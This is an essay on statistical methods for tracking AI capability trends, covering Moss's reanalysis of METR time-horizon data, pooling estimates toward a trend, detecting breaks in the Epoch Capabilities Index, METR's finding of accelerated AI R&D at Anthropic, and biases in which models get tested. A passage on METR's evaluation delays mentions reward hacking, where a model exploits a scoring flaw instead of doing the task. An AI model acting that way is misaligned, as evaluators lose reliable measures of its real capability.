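### Moss's joint analysis of METR's data

The nearest existing case is Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. It uses the results from METR's enlarged task suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The formulas amount to

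$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}},\qquad b_i\sim N(\alpha+\kappa\log t_i,\ \sigma_b^2),\qquad \theta_j\sim N(f(x_j),\ \sigma_v^2).$$

Each task has its own slope $a_i$, whereas METR gives each AI model its own slope. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time $t_i$, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. METR's method has no term for this variation.

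Moss fitted four shapes for the trend $f$. The table gives the average date at which the trend reaches each of two 50% time horizons, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of fully automated coding.

| Trend in ability | Numbers to estimate | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant growth rate) | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
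| Quadratic (accelerating) | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law (can speed up or slow down) | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating (levels off) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The four shapes fit the existing data about equally well. Moss compared their leave-one-out predictive scores, which add up the log-probability each version gives to results left out of its fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

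With the linear trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's two-stage estimate for models since 2023 is also about 4.3 months, so using dates in the individual estimates made little difference to the slope.

The four shapes score almost equally partly because of how the test works. Leave-one-out scoring usually hides one result at a time. If a model has results on two hundred other tasks, its capability is already well determined, so the trend has little effect on the prediction for the hidden task. Hiding all the results of a new model would be a much stronger test of the trend. The comparison also doesn't show whether dates improve the estimates, because all four versions use them.

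### Task difficulty and the 80% horizon

Moss's analysis drew the most attention for a claim about 80% horizons, which depends on the difficulty term and not on release dates. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor was about 22.

Because of this spread, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task of that length. At 50% the two agree, because the effects of easy and hard tasks balance. At 80%, easier tasks can raise the chance of passing by at most 20 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by much more, so the marginal horizon is shorter. For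 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes.

Moss first described METR's figures as typical horizons. Kwa replied that they are closer to marginal ones, because METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task, easy or hard. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's method matched the marginal definition either. Barry, a statistician then doing some work with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is the right one. But Barry's Bayesian model gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long.

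Barry suggested that the gap arose because Moss used one variance for all tasks, including those for which METR had only an expert's guess at the human time. Errors in those guesses then count as real differences in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon. Barry had measured the spread using only tasks that people had completed. The tenfold overstatement is therefore not established, but the gap does show that a modelling choice unrelated to dates can change an estimate far more than pulling it toward a trend would.

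### The circularity argument

The case against using release dates has four premises:

1. A joint analysis moves each model's estimate toward the trend, and moves it furthest when the model's own results are least certain.
2. The estimates then lie closer to the trend than the models themselves do, so they look like stronger evidence for the trend than they are.
3. A model that really departs from the trend moves toward it too, so the chart understates the departure.
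4. People consult capability charts mainly to learn the trend and to notice departures from it.

Evaluators should leave release dates out of a model's estimate. The advantage, according to Nguyen and Fithian, is that the exponential growth on METR's chart is then "entirely empirical".

The first premise is true by construction. An example shows how much the second and third matter. Suppose that models' true capabilities scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log horizon, and that each measurement has a standard error of 0.5. Each pooled estimate then keeps 26% of the raw estimate's gap from the trend. The standard deviation around the trend is 0.58 for the raw estimates, 0.30 for the true capabilities, and 0.15 for the pooled estimates.

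Fitting a new line to the pooled estimates gives the same slope as before. But pooling shrinks the residuals to 26% of their former size, so the reported standard error of the slope is too small by a factor of almost four. If progress sped up but the joint analysis assumed a straight line, pooling would also shrink the bend to 26% of its size in the raw estimates.

The flattening is worst for the newest models, because METR measures their horizons least precisely. With the same scatter of 0.3, the estimate for a model measured as precisely as o3 keeps 59% of its gap from the trend, while the estimate for one measured as poorly as Claude Opus 4.6 keeps 18%. A recent acceleration would show up mainly in these newest models.

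The second and third premises hold, but they are objections to treating pooled estimates as new measurements. A joint analysis avoids this when it estimates its own trend, because it compares the trend directly with the test results. The fourth premise is too broad, since some readers want to know about one model.

### Which estimate to use for which target

For a single model's capability, pooling can lower the average error. In the example above, the typical error falls from 0.50 to 0.26, or from a factor of 1.65 to a factor of 1.3. This average hides a cost to unusual models. If a model truly lies a distance $d$ from the trend, its pooled estimate has an average squared error of

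$$(1-w)^2d^2 + w^2s^2.$$

This exceeds the raw estimate's $s^2$ when $d$ is above 0.66, meaning the model's horizon is about 1.9 times longer or shorter than the trend implies. If the scatter is normal, only about 3% of models are that far from the trend. Those models may well include the first to use an important new training method, which is a good reason to publish the unpooled estimate too.

The highest raw score overestimates the level of the frontier on average, while the highest pooled estimate tends to be too low because pooled estimates are more bunched together than the true capabilities. A Bayesian analysis can avoid both errors by generating many plausible sets of capabilities, finding the highest value in each set, and averaging those values. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* traces the frontier this way.

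The rate of progress should come from the date-free estimates or from the joint analysis's own slope, never from a second line fitted through the pooled points. The same applies to testing for a break in the trend, but a joint analysis can do this only if the analyst allows the trend to have a break and compares the result with a smooth alternative.

Moss wanted to try a trend with a break but left it out because the computation took too long. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the analysis, fitted one. The break fell in early 2024, when the slope of ability rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit then combined the two versions, weighting them to predict as well as possible, and the trend with a break received 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well.

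### Judges who never hear the same case twice

When test items recur from year to year, they fix the scale, and assuming a smooth trend only reduces noise. Political science has a well-known example in which no items recur. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) estimates how the political positions of US Supreme Court justices changed between 1953 and 1999, using 3,450 non-unanimous cases and 29 justices, at most nine of whom voted on any case.

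Justice $j$ in term $t$ has a position $\theta_{jt}$ on a line from liberal to conservative, and votes to reverse the lower court in case $k$ if

$$\alpha_k+\beta_k\theta_{jt}+\varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Each position follows a random walk from one term to the next:

$$\theta_{jt}\sim N(\theta_{j,t-1},\ \Delta).$$

Setting $\Delta$ to 0 assumes that justices never change, while a very large $\Delta$ treats each term as a separate analysis. Martin and Quinn set $\Delta$ to 0.1 for every justice except William Douglas, for whom they used 0.001 because he was extreme and heard few cases in his last years.

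Every case belongs to a single term, so no two terms share an item. Suppose every justice moves a distance $c$ to the right in some term, and each $\alpha_k$ in that term falls by $\beta_k c$. The sum $\alpha_k+\beta_k\theta_{jt}$ stays the same, and so does the probability of every vote. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether the court moved right or received different cases. The estimate depends on the priors, and because the random walk makes small steps more likely, the model attributes most of a common shift to the cases.

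A justice's movement relative to the others is easier to establish. Harry Blackmun started well right of centre and retired well left of it. Martin and Quinn estimated a 0.00 probability that he was further right in 1980 than in his first term. When they reduced $\Delta$ to 0.01, several justices still showed clear trends, but at about 0.001 most of the curves became fairly flat.

Smoothing also almost always made the estimates more precise than analyzing each term separately. The smoothed estimates classified 76% of votes correctly, a modest improvement over 74% with fixed positions. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right 63% of the time.

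An evaluator who replaced an entire suite and retested no old models would face the same ambiguity. The consequences would be worse because scholars of the court mostly want to know where justices stand relative to one another, while the evaluator wants to know the common rise, which the smoothness assumption would then determine. Evaluators can avoid this by retesting a few old models as bridges, because a released model with fixed weights is like a justice whose $\Delta$ is known to be exactly zero.

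### Evidence that pooling helps

The clearest evidence from AI evaluations concerns the slope of METR's success curve, not the level of capability. In a note for METR, Barry pulled each model's slope toward the average, then tested the curves by holding out one model's results on one family of tasks at a time.

Pulling the models' slopes more strongly toward a common value kept improving predictions, so the best version gave every model the same slope. It had better squared error and log-probability than every other curve Barry tried. Nguyen and Fithian, who hid each family from all the models at once, also found the shared slope better on 11 of 12 measures.

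Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently added more noise than information. But sharing a slope pools across models rather than across time, because shuffling the release dates would not change the shared slope. Sharing also works because slopes differ little between models. The result doesn't show that an evaluator should pool capabilities, because those differ enormously.

The four-axis index comes closer to a test of pooling across time. It has scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. The researchers added a prior that favors improvement from each release to the next within a product line, such as Claude Opus, with a larger expected gain when the gap between releases is longer. A release can still get a lower estimate than its predecessor if its scores are low enough.

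Adding this prior made repeated runs of the program produce the same four axes, which they hadn't done before, and improved the leave-one-out predictive score by 109 points, with a standard error of 17. These gains can't all be attributed to release dates, because the prior also ties together versions of one model that differ only in how long they reason, and those versions probably have very similar scores whatever their release date.

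The index also gives an example of circularity. Its fourth axis depends mainly on old question-and-answer benchmarks, and nobody had tested frontier models on the ones that define it most clearly. Recent models' positions on that axis therefore came from the prior. A trend through those positions would have reflected only the improvement the researchers had assumed, so they left the axis out of their forecasts.

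### A proposed test of pooling across time

One could test whether the results of earlier models help predict how a new model will do on tasks that the analyst has not seen it attempt. This test is a proposal rather than a published result, but METR's public data contain enough information to run it.

The analyst takes the models in order of release, starting once there are enough to fit a trend. For each new model, the analyst hides half of the task families and estimates capability from the other half in two ways. One estimate uses only the new model's visible results. The other adds a prior centred on the trend of earlier models. Both use the same task difficulties and success-curve slope, estimated only from earlier models, so they differ only in whether they use the trend.

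The comparison is the difference in log-probability over the set $H_j$ of hidden tasks:

$$D_j = \sum_{i\in H_j}\Bigl[\log p^{\text{trend}}_{ij}-\log p^{\text{alone}}_{ij}\Bigr].$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that each version assigned to the observed result. If $D_j$ is positive on average, pooling across time helped. Each task should count once, regardless of how many times the model attempted it.

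A rough calculation suggests that a dozen models should be enough for the test if the results are averaged over many random splits of each model's tasks. The calculation assumes that the full suite measures a log horizon with a standard error of 0.4 and that models scatter by 0.3 around a known trend. Predictions of the log horizon that the hidden half alone would give then have an average squared error of 0.64 without the trend and 0.39 with it. With one random split per model, this improvement varies so much between models that it would take about 33 of them for the expected gain to reach two standard errors. Averaging over many splits removes most of that variation. The calculation also treats the models' errors as independent, so the real number would be higher.

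The analyst should repeat the test with only a tenth of the families visible, because the trend can help an estimate more when a model has few results. A version of the test for the ECI would hide half of each new model's benchmark scores, leaving many models with only a few.

Using the trend could improve estimates on average but worsen them for unusual models. Before scoring anything, the analyst should list the releases that introduced a new training method, such as OpenAI's first reasoning models, and report their results separately. If the results show this pattern, an evaluator could use pooled estimates for routine releases and unpooled ones when a developer announces a new method. Like other hold-out tests, this one can't detect errors that affect visible and hidden tasks alike, such as overestimates of how long every task takes humans.

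## Whether capability changes smoothly

A trend can improve the estimate for a new model only if capability stays close to a curve that the analyst can describe. People who ask whether AI progress is smooth may mean any of three claims, which can all be true of the same data. First, each release is a jump, because a model with fixed weights does not improve before the next release. Second, the level of the frontier may still follow a smooth curve if the jumps are small and frequent. Third, the slope of that curve may change suddenly.

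### Jumps, level and slope in the ECI

In Epoch AI's September 2026 update on the ECI frontier, 13 reasoning models set a new high on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-5 Pro to 6.6 points for o1-mini. Yet all 13 scores are within about 2.2 points (about eight weeks of progress) of a straight line that rises 14 points a year. Extended to late October 2026, the line gives 167, and the models just behind the leaders that month scored 166.

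The slope changed in 2024. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning frontier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises only 6 points a year. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The break was therefore both a jump in level and a change in slope, which affect forecasts differently.

### What stretching the axis can change

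Let $y(t)$ be the frontier's capability on one scale, and let $z = g(y)$ be the same capability on another scale, where $g$ is smooth and increasing. Then

$$z' = g'(y)\,y', \qquad z'' = g''(y)\,(y')^2 + g'(y)\,y''.$$

If $y$ rises in a straight line, $y''$ is zero, but $z$ still curves wherever $g''$ is not zero. For example, a time horizon that doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart but curves upward on a chart in hours. A horizon that grows by 2 hours every six months forms a straight line in hours but flattens on a logarithmic chart.

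A sudden change of slope is harder to remove by stretching the scale. Suppose $y'$ goes from $b_1$ to $b_2$ at a break with no jump in $y$. Because $y$ is the same just before and just after the break, so is $g'(y)$, and the ratio of the slopes is $b_2/b_1$ on every smooth scale. Only a stretch with a kink at that same level can hide the break. Stretching also preserves the order of the models and the date the frontier passed each one. In practice, a few noisy points are rarely enough to distinguish a sudden change of slope from a gradual bend, so people can disagree about acceleration because they prefer different scales.

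### Tasks that take longer without getting harder

METR's fit assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a curve $f$ estimated from the data:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$ and $\beta$ is a slope common to all models. The curve $f$ is a monotone spline, a series of smoothly joined pieces that can flatten but never fall. METR had tried splines without improving on the straight line, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model. With a single shared curve, the results of all 26 models determine its shape. A fuller version also lets each task and task family deviate from $f$ in its own way, and accounts for the similarity of repeated attempts.

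To test the curve, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores: the log-probability of the results, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and two measures of how well the 50% and 80% horizons separate successes from failures. Both versions of the analysis beat the straight line on all four scores under each of three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 comparisons in total. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

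The curve's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could make ability appear to accelerate when it is rising steadily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ability rises by 1 unit every six months, and that difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of human time outside this range and by 0.2 units inside it. The horizon would double every six months outside the range and about every five weeks inside it. It would cross the range, which spans 3.9 doublings, in under 5 months instead of the 23 it would take at the slower rate.

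METR's published chart doesn't show such a surge, because a straight-line fit averages over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and visibly better than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability with its axis labeled in hours. This supports reading its trend as a trend in ability, but makes the labels between 2 and 30 minutes less reliable. Nobody knows the shape of $f$ beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply, and a steep one would look like a slowdown.

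### The argument that no scale has equal intervals

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, thinks the problem affects every scale of AI capability. To say that progress has sped up, we need a unit that represents the same amount of capability at every level, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Test scores only rank models. The ECI's apparently equal intervals come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Other curves can fit the scores about as well, and if the shape of the curve may differ between benchmarks, the scores determine only the order of the models.

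Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doubts that those units measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6's was about 7 hours longer. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have added more capability than all previous progress in AI. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion, but then the analyst has chosen the scale because its results look plausible.

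Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration could appear even if the models' rate of progress did not change. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many of the newer benchmarks test reasoning. Steady progress could then look faster once models moved from the older tests to the newer ones. If both measures have this flaw, their agreement is not independent evidence of acceleration.

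The best reply is that some comparisons don't need equal intervals. Stretching the axis affects every developer's models in the same way at a given level, so it can't bend one company's curve there and leave another's straight. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that the industry's 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check of this claim.

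| Developer and period | ECI at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI, September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 15 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to April 2026 | 150.0 to 161.7 | 17 |
| Anthropic, July 2023 to October 2024 | 119.5 to 134.3 | 12 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to August 2025 | 134.3 to 144.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic, August 2025 to June 2026 | 144.4 to 162.5 | 21 |

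OpenAI's rate of improvement rose sharply as its models' scores went from about 130 to 137. Anthropic's models passed through the same range between June 2024 and February 2025, but their rate barely changed. It was 12 points a year up to October 2024 and 13 over the next ten months. If a fault in the scale had produced the whole acceleration, Anthropic's rate would have risen sharply too. This check is rough because each rate depends on just two models. GPT-4's 90% interval alone is 9 points wide, so OpenAI's early rate could easily have been 5 points a year instead of 2.

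The reply does not refute Lewis's point that "progress doubled" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a scale. But "the ECI frontier rose 14 points a year instead of 6" has a definite meaning, as does a forecast that models will reach a given score by a given date.

### Eight curves and four measures

Moss's four trend shapes fitted METR's data about equally well, but Moss tested them by hiding only single results. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI used a harder test, fitting each curve to earlier models' results and using it to predict those of later models. It compared eight curves. In their formulas, $t$ is time in years and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

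| Curve | Formula or rule | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Jump and change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break at an estimated date | Possible sudden change |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
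| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Acceleration at an estimated power |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Growth in proportion to past gains |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at a finite date |

They applied each curve to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. They then added one model at a time to the fitting data and predicted the rest again, until the data ran out. This method, called expanding-window validation, imitates real forecasting, where only past data are available. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the next six months.

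The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test is strong evidence that progress sped up but does not determine the exact growth rate. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the test with four ways of selecting and spacing the data.

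The exception was WeirdML, which a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and have no external tools, and recent training has not emphasised this kind of work. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train on many problems. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

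The researchers could label models for the reasoning split because the break had already happened, whereas nobody in early 2024 knew to make this distinction. The labels also nearly match a division by date, since the September update counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Developers increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each answer over the same few months, so the data can't show which of these changes mattered.

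### An alarm for the next acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect an acceleration with their capability scale. They simulated benchmark scores in which the models' rate of progress suddenly doubled while the benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They then estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one break to the frontier models, and flagged an acceleration if the slope after the break exceeded the earlier slope by a set ratio.

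With moderate noise, the acceleration was detected two to three months after it happened. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

The speed came at the price of frequent false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the alarm still went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose that a real acceleration has a 20% chance of being under way and that the test always catches it. An alarm is then right only

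$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.38} \approx 40\%$$

of the time. Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

On real data, the method put the break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold of 2. The estimated date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and Korenblit's reanalysis of METR's data also put the break in early 2024.

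A jump in level may explain these early dates. A continuous broken line can't represent a jump, so it starts to rise sooner. Epoch AI's two ECI lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before o1-mini's release. An analyst who took the estimated date literally would look for a cause in the wrong months.

### METR's finding on Anthropic

The most recent claim of a break is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, a small team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

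The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range extends well below the interval, which accounts for noise within one analysis but not for the choice of analysis. Overall, METR judged that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

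Outsiders cannot check most of the case for this judgment, so they have to rely on METR for much of it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redactions don't make the conclusion wrong. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

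The published points fit more than one shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in slope, but thinks that adding the unreleased models rules this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well.

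These shapes look similar over the past year but diverge over the next. The steeper trend on METR's chart rises about 29 points a year, so the older one rose about 15. Over the coming year, the index should rise by 29 points if only the slope changed, by 25 if there was a jump and the slope became 1.63 times as steep, and by 15 if there was only a jump.

nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's break was simply the 2024 break arriving late. OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by a factor of about two, and large-scale training for reasoning could explain both. On this reading, the industry has not accelerated twice, and Anthropic's recent pace says less about AI speeding up its own development. The timing fits, but the argument does not address the internal evidence that METR saw and could not publish.

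### What pooling across a break costs

How long does it take to notice a break? For $n$ releases spaced evenly $d$ months apart, each with an error of $\sigma$ doublings, the standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{\sigma}{d\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}.$$

Suppose a model is released every six weeks and each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.9 doublings, about the same as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, the slope rises by 0.11 doublings a month, from 0.143 to 0.25. The last two columns give the chance that a standard test at the 5% level detects this change.

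| Releases after the break | Slope error, doublings a month | Chance, old slope known | Chance, old slope estimated from as many releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 over 12 months | 0.09 | 21% | 13% |
| 16 over 24 months | 0.03 | 91% | 64% |

After a year, the uncertainty in the new slope is almost as large as the change in slope, so the analyst will probably miss the change. A second year cuts that uncertainty by nearly two thirds, because it adds releases and spreads them over a longer period.

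Suppose the analyst has 16 releases over 24 months, does not know that the trend broke halfway through, and fits one straight line. On average, its slope will be midway between the two true slopes, at 0.196 doublings a month, or a doubling time of 5.1 months instead of the current 4. The line will be about 18% too low at the newest model, and its forecast for one year later will be only slightly more than half the true horizon.

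Even so, the single line estimates the current slope more accurately than a line through the last eight releases. Its typical error, including bias, is 0.06 doublings a month, compared with 0.09 for the shorter line. Using the old data mainly does harm by making the reported uncertainty misleading, since the single line's 95% interval would contain the current slope only 62% of the time.

Discarding the old data works better when measurements are more precise. For a break of this size and this spacing of releases, the two methods are equally accurate when the error per model is 0.56 doublings. The errors in METR's least certain horizons are above that threshold. The ECI's error is well below it, since frontier reasoning models scatter around Epoch AI's line by about 1.2 points, and 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index was launched. This helps explain why the 2024 break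 is so much easier to see in the ECI.

### Ways to allow for a break

The most direct remedy is to add a break to the trend:

$$f(x) = a + bx + c\,(x-t_0)_+ + d\,\mathbf{1}(x \ge t_0).$$

The term $(x-t_0)_+$ is zero before the break date $t_0$ and counts the months after it, so $c$ is the change in slope. The last term adds a jump of size $d$. In the example with eight releases on each side, assuming no jump reduces the error in the current slope from 0.09 to 0.07 doublings a month. But if the models did jump by one doubling, that assumption raises the estimated slope by 0.06, more than half the change the analyst is looking for.

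When the break date is unknown, a search over many dates will often find one where chance has produced an apparent change. Epoch AI's piecewise curve therefore includes a break only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters. Some trends need more than one break. *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% horizon as stagnating after GPT-4, then rising fast, then returning to its earlier slope after o3. With 15 or 20 models, estimating two dates and three slopes leaves little data for testing the result.

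A smoother can instead adapt its bandwidth, using a wide window where the trend is straight and a narrow one near a break. One common rule starts with a narrow window and widens it until the new estimate differs from the narrower ones by more than noise can explain. This rule doesn't require a break date, but it does need precise data. In the example, the slopes from eight and sixteen releases differ on average by only 0.6 standard errors, so the rule would usually choose the wide window and smooth over the break. If the error per model were a quarter of a doubling, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, and the rule would often stop widening the window before it smoothed over the break.

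Fitting separate curves to different types of model works best when the developer announces the change, because the analyst can then start a new line with the first model of the new type instead of inferring a break from the scores. The new slope is least certain at the beginning. With three releases over three months, the slope error is 0.42 doublings a month, four times the change in the example. Until more models arrive, it is safer to let the new type start at its own level but keep the old slope, with an interval wide enough to allow for a change in slope.

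Dividing the data by developer has a similar drawback, but it can reveal a break that the combined trend hides. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the companies did speed up at different times, the combined figure describes none of them well, and an analyst who relied on it would underestimate Anthropic's next model.

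## Which models are measured, and when

A trend can include only the models that someone tested. If the decision to test a model depends on how capable it is, a smoother can give the wrong curve even when every score is accurate.

### The assumption about timing

A smoother treats the subjects measured near a date as typical of all subjects at that date. Yao and colleagues assume that the times and number of measurements are unrelated to the values measured, and Murphy and colleagues keep this assumption in their version for censored data.

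The assumption often fails in medicine, because patients may visit a clinic more often when their health is getting worse, as noted in Sang, Kong and Yang (2022), *Functional principal component analysis for longitudinal observations with sampling at random*. Dropout can bias the average in the opposite direction, because the average improves if the sickest patients die or leave the study, even when nobody has recovered.

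An AI model's release date can depend on its capability, because a developer may wait until the model clearly beats the last one. Suppose Anthropic released a new Claude Opus only when its time horizon had doubled. The earlier calculation predicted 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6 because only 2.5 months had passed since Opus 4.5. Under this release rule, the right prediction would be 10 hours, however short the gap. A smoother based on gains proportional to elapsed time would shrink the estimates for such quick successors too far.

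Other models stay inside the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whereas the November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. If public models always trail internal ones by the same number of months, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one. But if the lag fell from four months to one over a year, the public frontier would make fifteen months of progress in twelve, so progress would look 25% faster even if the pace of research had not changed.

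### What reaches METR's chart

METR says its coverage has gaps because its capacity is limited. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. According to Metavert, all three were still listed in October 2026.

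One of these gaps shows how coverage can distort a chart. METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.7. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Mythos Preview was about 6 points above the company's earlier trend, and Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it. Limited capacity may fully explain the omission, but the chart still includes only the more exceptional of the two releases.

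METR sometimes selects models by capability. Its January 2026 update, for example, left out models far from the frontier. By METR's count, 17 of the 33 models on the old suite were state of the art, compared with 11 of the 14 on the new one. This selection makes sense for tracing the frontier, but it leaves a poor sample for estimating how widely ordinary models scatter around the trend, which a smoother requires.

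Results also arrive late. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and published the result on release day. Results came 15 days after release for Opus 4.6, a month after for Mythos Preview and 11 weeks after for Gemini 3 Pro.

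METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, so it cannot withhold a result because it is surprising or unwelcome. However, the strongest models are the hardest to estimate reliably. Nguyen and Fithian note that regular updates to the chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, the model that prompted METR's 16-hour warning.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

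An index built from many benchmarks can also overstate a model's capability, because developers choose which of their own results to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, each of which gives an estimate of the model's ECI with an independent error of 4 points. If it publishes only the five most favourable results, the combined estimate will be about 3 points too high on average. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so this bias equals about 11 weeks of progress.

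Outside evaluators can face similar limits when they rely on a developer's data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information and redact non-public material from METR's assessment of the company. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table for benchmarks would let analysts distinguish a test that nobody ran from one whose score the developer withheld.

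### Weighting by the chance of being tested

Sang and colleagues correct for informative visits by giving less weight to measurements that were more likely to happen. They first estimate each patient's visit rate at time $t$ from recorded characteristics $Z_i(t)$:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,\exp\bigl[g\{Z_i(t)\}^{\top}\beta\bigr].$$

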